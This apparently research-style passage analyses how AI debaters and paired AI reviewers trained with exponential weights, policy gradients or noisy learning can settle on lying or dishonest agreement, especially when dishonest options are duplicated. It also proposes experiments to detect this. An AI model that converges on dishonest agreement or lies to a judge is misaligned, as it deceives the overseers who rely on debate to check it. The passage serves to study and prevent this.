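In the two-answer debate discussed earlier, honesty strictly dominates lying if the judge prefers the right answer more than half the time. Copies of the lie then can't change which answer exponential weights converges to, but they slow the convergence. Suppose the judge prefers the right answer 60% of the time, so that honesty wins 10 percentage points more often than lying whatever the opponent does. With γ = 1, a debater that starts with equal weight on the two answers reaches 90% honesty after 22 rounds. If the lie has 1,000 wordings and each starts with the same weight as the truth, the debater takes 91 rounds.

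The delay is much longer with a basic policy gradient, because the probability of a rarely used strategy changes slowly. With the same learning rate, the delay rises from about 66 rounds to about 10,000. These figures assume that the model knows the average payoff of every answer. A model that learns only from the answers it gives might not try the honest one for a long time, and training might stop before the model becomes honest.

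The problem is worse when the judge prefers the right answer exactly half the time. A debater can then switch answers without lowering its payoff, so neither answer is closed under better replies, and only the whole table is. Boone and Mertikopoulos's theorem therefore can't be used to predict which answer a debater will learn to give, and neither can an invariant theory.

### What researchers have proved about learning to debate

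*AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early formal treatment of learning in debate. It models debate as a repeated game between two players, each choosing from a vast set of possible statements. There are roughly 2¹⁷⁰⁰ strings of 100 English words, by the paper's estimate. That is too many for a learner to keep a separate weight for each, and many of them mean the same thing.

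Chen and colleagues measured learning by regret. External regret is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. Internal regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing one strategy with another every time it used the first. Earlier work had shown that no efficient method can keep external regret low with only an oracle that finds the best reply to the opponent's past statements. They therefore assumed an oracle that can find the best reply after the learner adds random noise to the payoffs. With this oracle, their algorithm keeps internal regret low in a reasonable amount of time.

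If both players use the algorithm, their joint behaviour over the whole run approaches a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a random signal may coordinate the players' choices, but no player can gain by replacing one of its choices with another. The theorem does not involve honesty. Chen and colleagues expect the more truthful player to win most rounds of a long debate, but they do not prove it. In the reviewers' game, always agreeing dishonestly is a correlated equilibrium with zero regret.

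Copying a strategy also affects the algorithm. It adds separate noise to each possible replacement of one strategy by another, so a strategy with two copies has two chances of a favourable draw. Using the same noise for both copies would remove this advantage, but the learner would first have to recognise them as copies. Copies barely weaken the theorem's guarantee, because the bound on regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies.

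Low regret is also weaker evidence of sensible play than it may seem. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that people often credit no-regret self-play with reaching correlated equilibria when it reaches only the looser coarse correlated equilibria. Boone and Mertikopoulos discuss an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which players use only strictly dominated strategies yet never have positive external regret. In two-player zero-sum games, such as most debates, low regret does guarantee that average behaviour approaches equilibrium. But behaviour can still cycle or become chaotic from round to round, and developers deploy a particular model rather than the average of a training run.

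Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that learn by reasoning about past rounds, with no further training. Each agent forms beliefs about its opponent's strategy, draws one possible strategy at random from those beliefs, and responds to it. Kang proved that such agents eventually behave much as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, so it doesn't cover a debate in which three answers beat one another in a circle. It also doesn't establish whether the reviewers will agree on honesty or dishonesty. That may depend on their starting beliefs, in which case giving equal weight to every listed strategy means that adding copies of one can again change the outcome.

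### Random exploration and small mistakes

*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) describes Selten's trembling-hand perfection using games in which every action must be played with at least some small probability ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these games as ε goes to zero. Reinforcement learning often includes random exploration, which also gives every action a minimum probability. This similarity suggests that training might find perfect equilibria, but doesn't establish it.

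Trembling-hand perfection allows different mistakes to have different probabilities, while exploration usually treats all listed actions alike. Suppose a judge can't tell the right answer from the wrong one, and the debaters can also give either of two absurd answers. Against the first absurd answer, the right answer wins 90% of the time and the wrong one 80%. Against the second, these figures are reversed. If debaters explore both absurd answers equally often, the differences cancel out. If the second absurd answer is listed twice and debaters explore each of the five options 1% of the time, lying wins 0.1 percentage points more often than honesty, which is a tiny incentive. Trembling-hand perfection permits both honesty and lying with or without the duplicate, so it is invariant to the copy, unlike the exploration method.

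Exploration doesn't move the reviewers away from dishonest agreement. Reviewers who are otherwise dishonest would have to choose strategies at random more than 91% of the time before honesty earned a higher reward. With the copy on the list, even choosing at random every time wouldn't be enough, because they would be honest only a third of the time.

Noise can help if reviewers never stop making random choices and are less likely to make mistakes that lose more payoff. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a two-strategy game like the reviewers', this is the equilibrium reached from the larger share of starting points, which here is honesty. Suppose the reviewers take turns revising their choices and pick each strategy with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ is the amount of noise. In the long run, each combination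 of strategies occurs in proportion to exp(shared payoff/τ). Without the copy, honest agreement is more common than dishonest agreement at every noise level. Adding the copy creates four ways to agree dishonestly, so honest agreement is more common only if τ is below 0.144.

So if the noise is small enough, the copy no longer matters, but the reviewers take a long time to leave dishonest agreement. At τ = 0.144, a reviewer with a dishonest partner tries honesty about once in 2,000 choices. With ten dishonest wordings, τ would have to be below 0.043, and the reviewer would try honesty about once in 100 billion choices. A theorem about vanishing noise can therefore be correct without predicting the result of any training run a developer could afford.

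Anagnostides and colleagues studied how hard it is to find refined equilibria in potential games, where a single function gives what any player gains by switching actions. These include games with a shared reward, such as the reviewers' game. If the players interact only in pairs, gradient descent with a minimum probability ε for every action can find perfect equilibria. But in some three-player games, ε has to be doubly exponentially small to guarantee a result near a perfect equilibrium. In some games, a sequence of best replies reaches a Nash equilibrium quickly but takes exponentially long to reach a perfect one, while in others the reverse is true.

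In January 2026, Kubíček and colleagues reported that a refinement more than halved exploitability in some benchmark games. This is the best evidence that refinements can improve play in practice. Their method gives a minimum probability to each choice that the auxiliary game adds for the opponent, and they built this requirement into two standard methods for solving games with little overhead. Ordinary training did not find these better equilibria, so the results support using refinements to design algorithms, not to forecast what an unmodified learner will do. The designer also chooses the weights that set the minimum probabilities. If each listed choice got the same weight, listing one twice would double its total weight.

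### Do people play equivalent games alike?

Economists have tested whether people respond to changes in presentation that an invariant theory ignores. Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson, in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, showed participants two-person games both as trees and as payoff tables. All the games had the same equilibrium outcomes, but the presentation significantly affected the strategies people chose. The effect was strongest in the simplest games, where people who saw a table were more likely to make empty threats and to fear them. Sam's threat to dispute Ruth's finding is also empty, and this is easier to see in the tree, which shows Sam choosing after Ruth has published.

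*Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* reports three experiments on contributing to a public good, sharing a limited resource and coordinating on a choice. People played differently in game trees that had the same payoff table, and the differences followed recognisable features of the trees. Kohlberg and Mertens regard changing the order of unobserved moves as inessential, but people can use that order to coordinate.

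Experimenters sometimes ask participants for a complete plan in advance and sometimes let them decide as the game unfolds. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* argues that the two procedures are strategically equivalent when the payoffs in one are a rescaled version of the payoffs in the other, and that this condition can fail. When it fails, the two procedures are different games and participants have good reason to behave differently, so a difference in behaviour does not show that they violate invariance.

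Some people may also misunderstand the game they are playing. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or continue, and backward induction implies that the first player should end it at once. *Representation effects in the centipede game* describes an experiment that made the payoffs harder to read in two ways. In both cases, people ended the game even further from the point the equilibrium predicts. This suggests that part of the usual departure from equilibrium comes from misunderstanding the game.

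None of these experiments added a copied strategy, so they don't measure its effect in the reviewers' game. They do show that people can behave differently in games with equivalent payoffs. Kang's review of earlier studies found that language models' play can also change markedly after small changes in framing or instructions, although larger models and better reasoning procedures help.

### How a designer could measure the effect

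A designer can test for sensitivity to copies by training the same models several times with different lists of options. One list would contain each option once, another would repeat the dishonest option, and a third would repeat the honest one. Further lists could use rewordings instead of exact copies. The rewards, the judge and the amount of training should stay the same. The designer would compare how often training ends in honesty with each list. If the true rates for two lists were 90% and 60%, about 32 runs with each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

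The designer should also check that the rewordings are copies. If the judge accepts one wording more often than another, the new option changes the debaters' incentives, so a different outcome is not evidence against invariance. The designer could test this by entering each wording in the same debates, with the rest of the text unchanged, and comparing how often each wins.

A first step that takes less compute is to sample the models before training and record how often they choose honesty from each list. In the reviewers' game, a fall from 50% to 33% would be a warning, because it crosses the threshold of 45%. The designer could then repeat the training with the starting probabilities adjusted so that honesty has the same total weight under every list. If the outcomes match, the copies affected them only by changing the starting probabilities, as happens with exponential weights. If the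 outcomes still differ, the learning rule depends on how the list divides the options.

If only the starting point matters, the designer could first train the models on honest examples until honesty is well above the threshold. Raising the reward for honest agreement would also lower the threshold, but not always by enough. With ten dishonest wordings, one honest wording and equal starting weights, the reward for honest agreement would have to be more than ten times the reward for dishonest agreement. A better solution is to change the rules so that honesty earns a higher reward whatever the other reviewer does, for instance by checking some reports independently and rewarding each reviewer for accuracy instead of agreement. Exponential weights would then lead to honesty from any starting point that gives it some weight, though the designer would still have to check that training runs for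 long enough. Guan and Hou's prover-estimator models, for example, had hardly changed when training ended.
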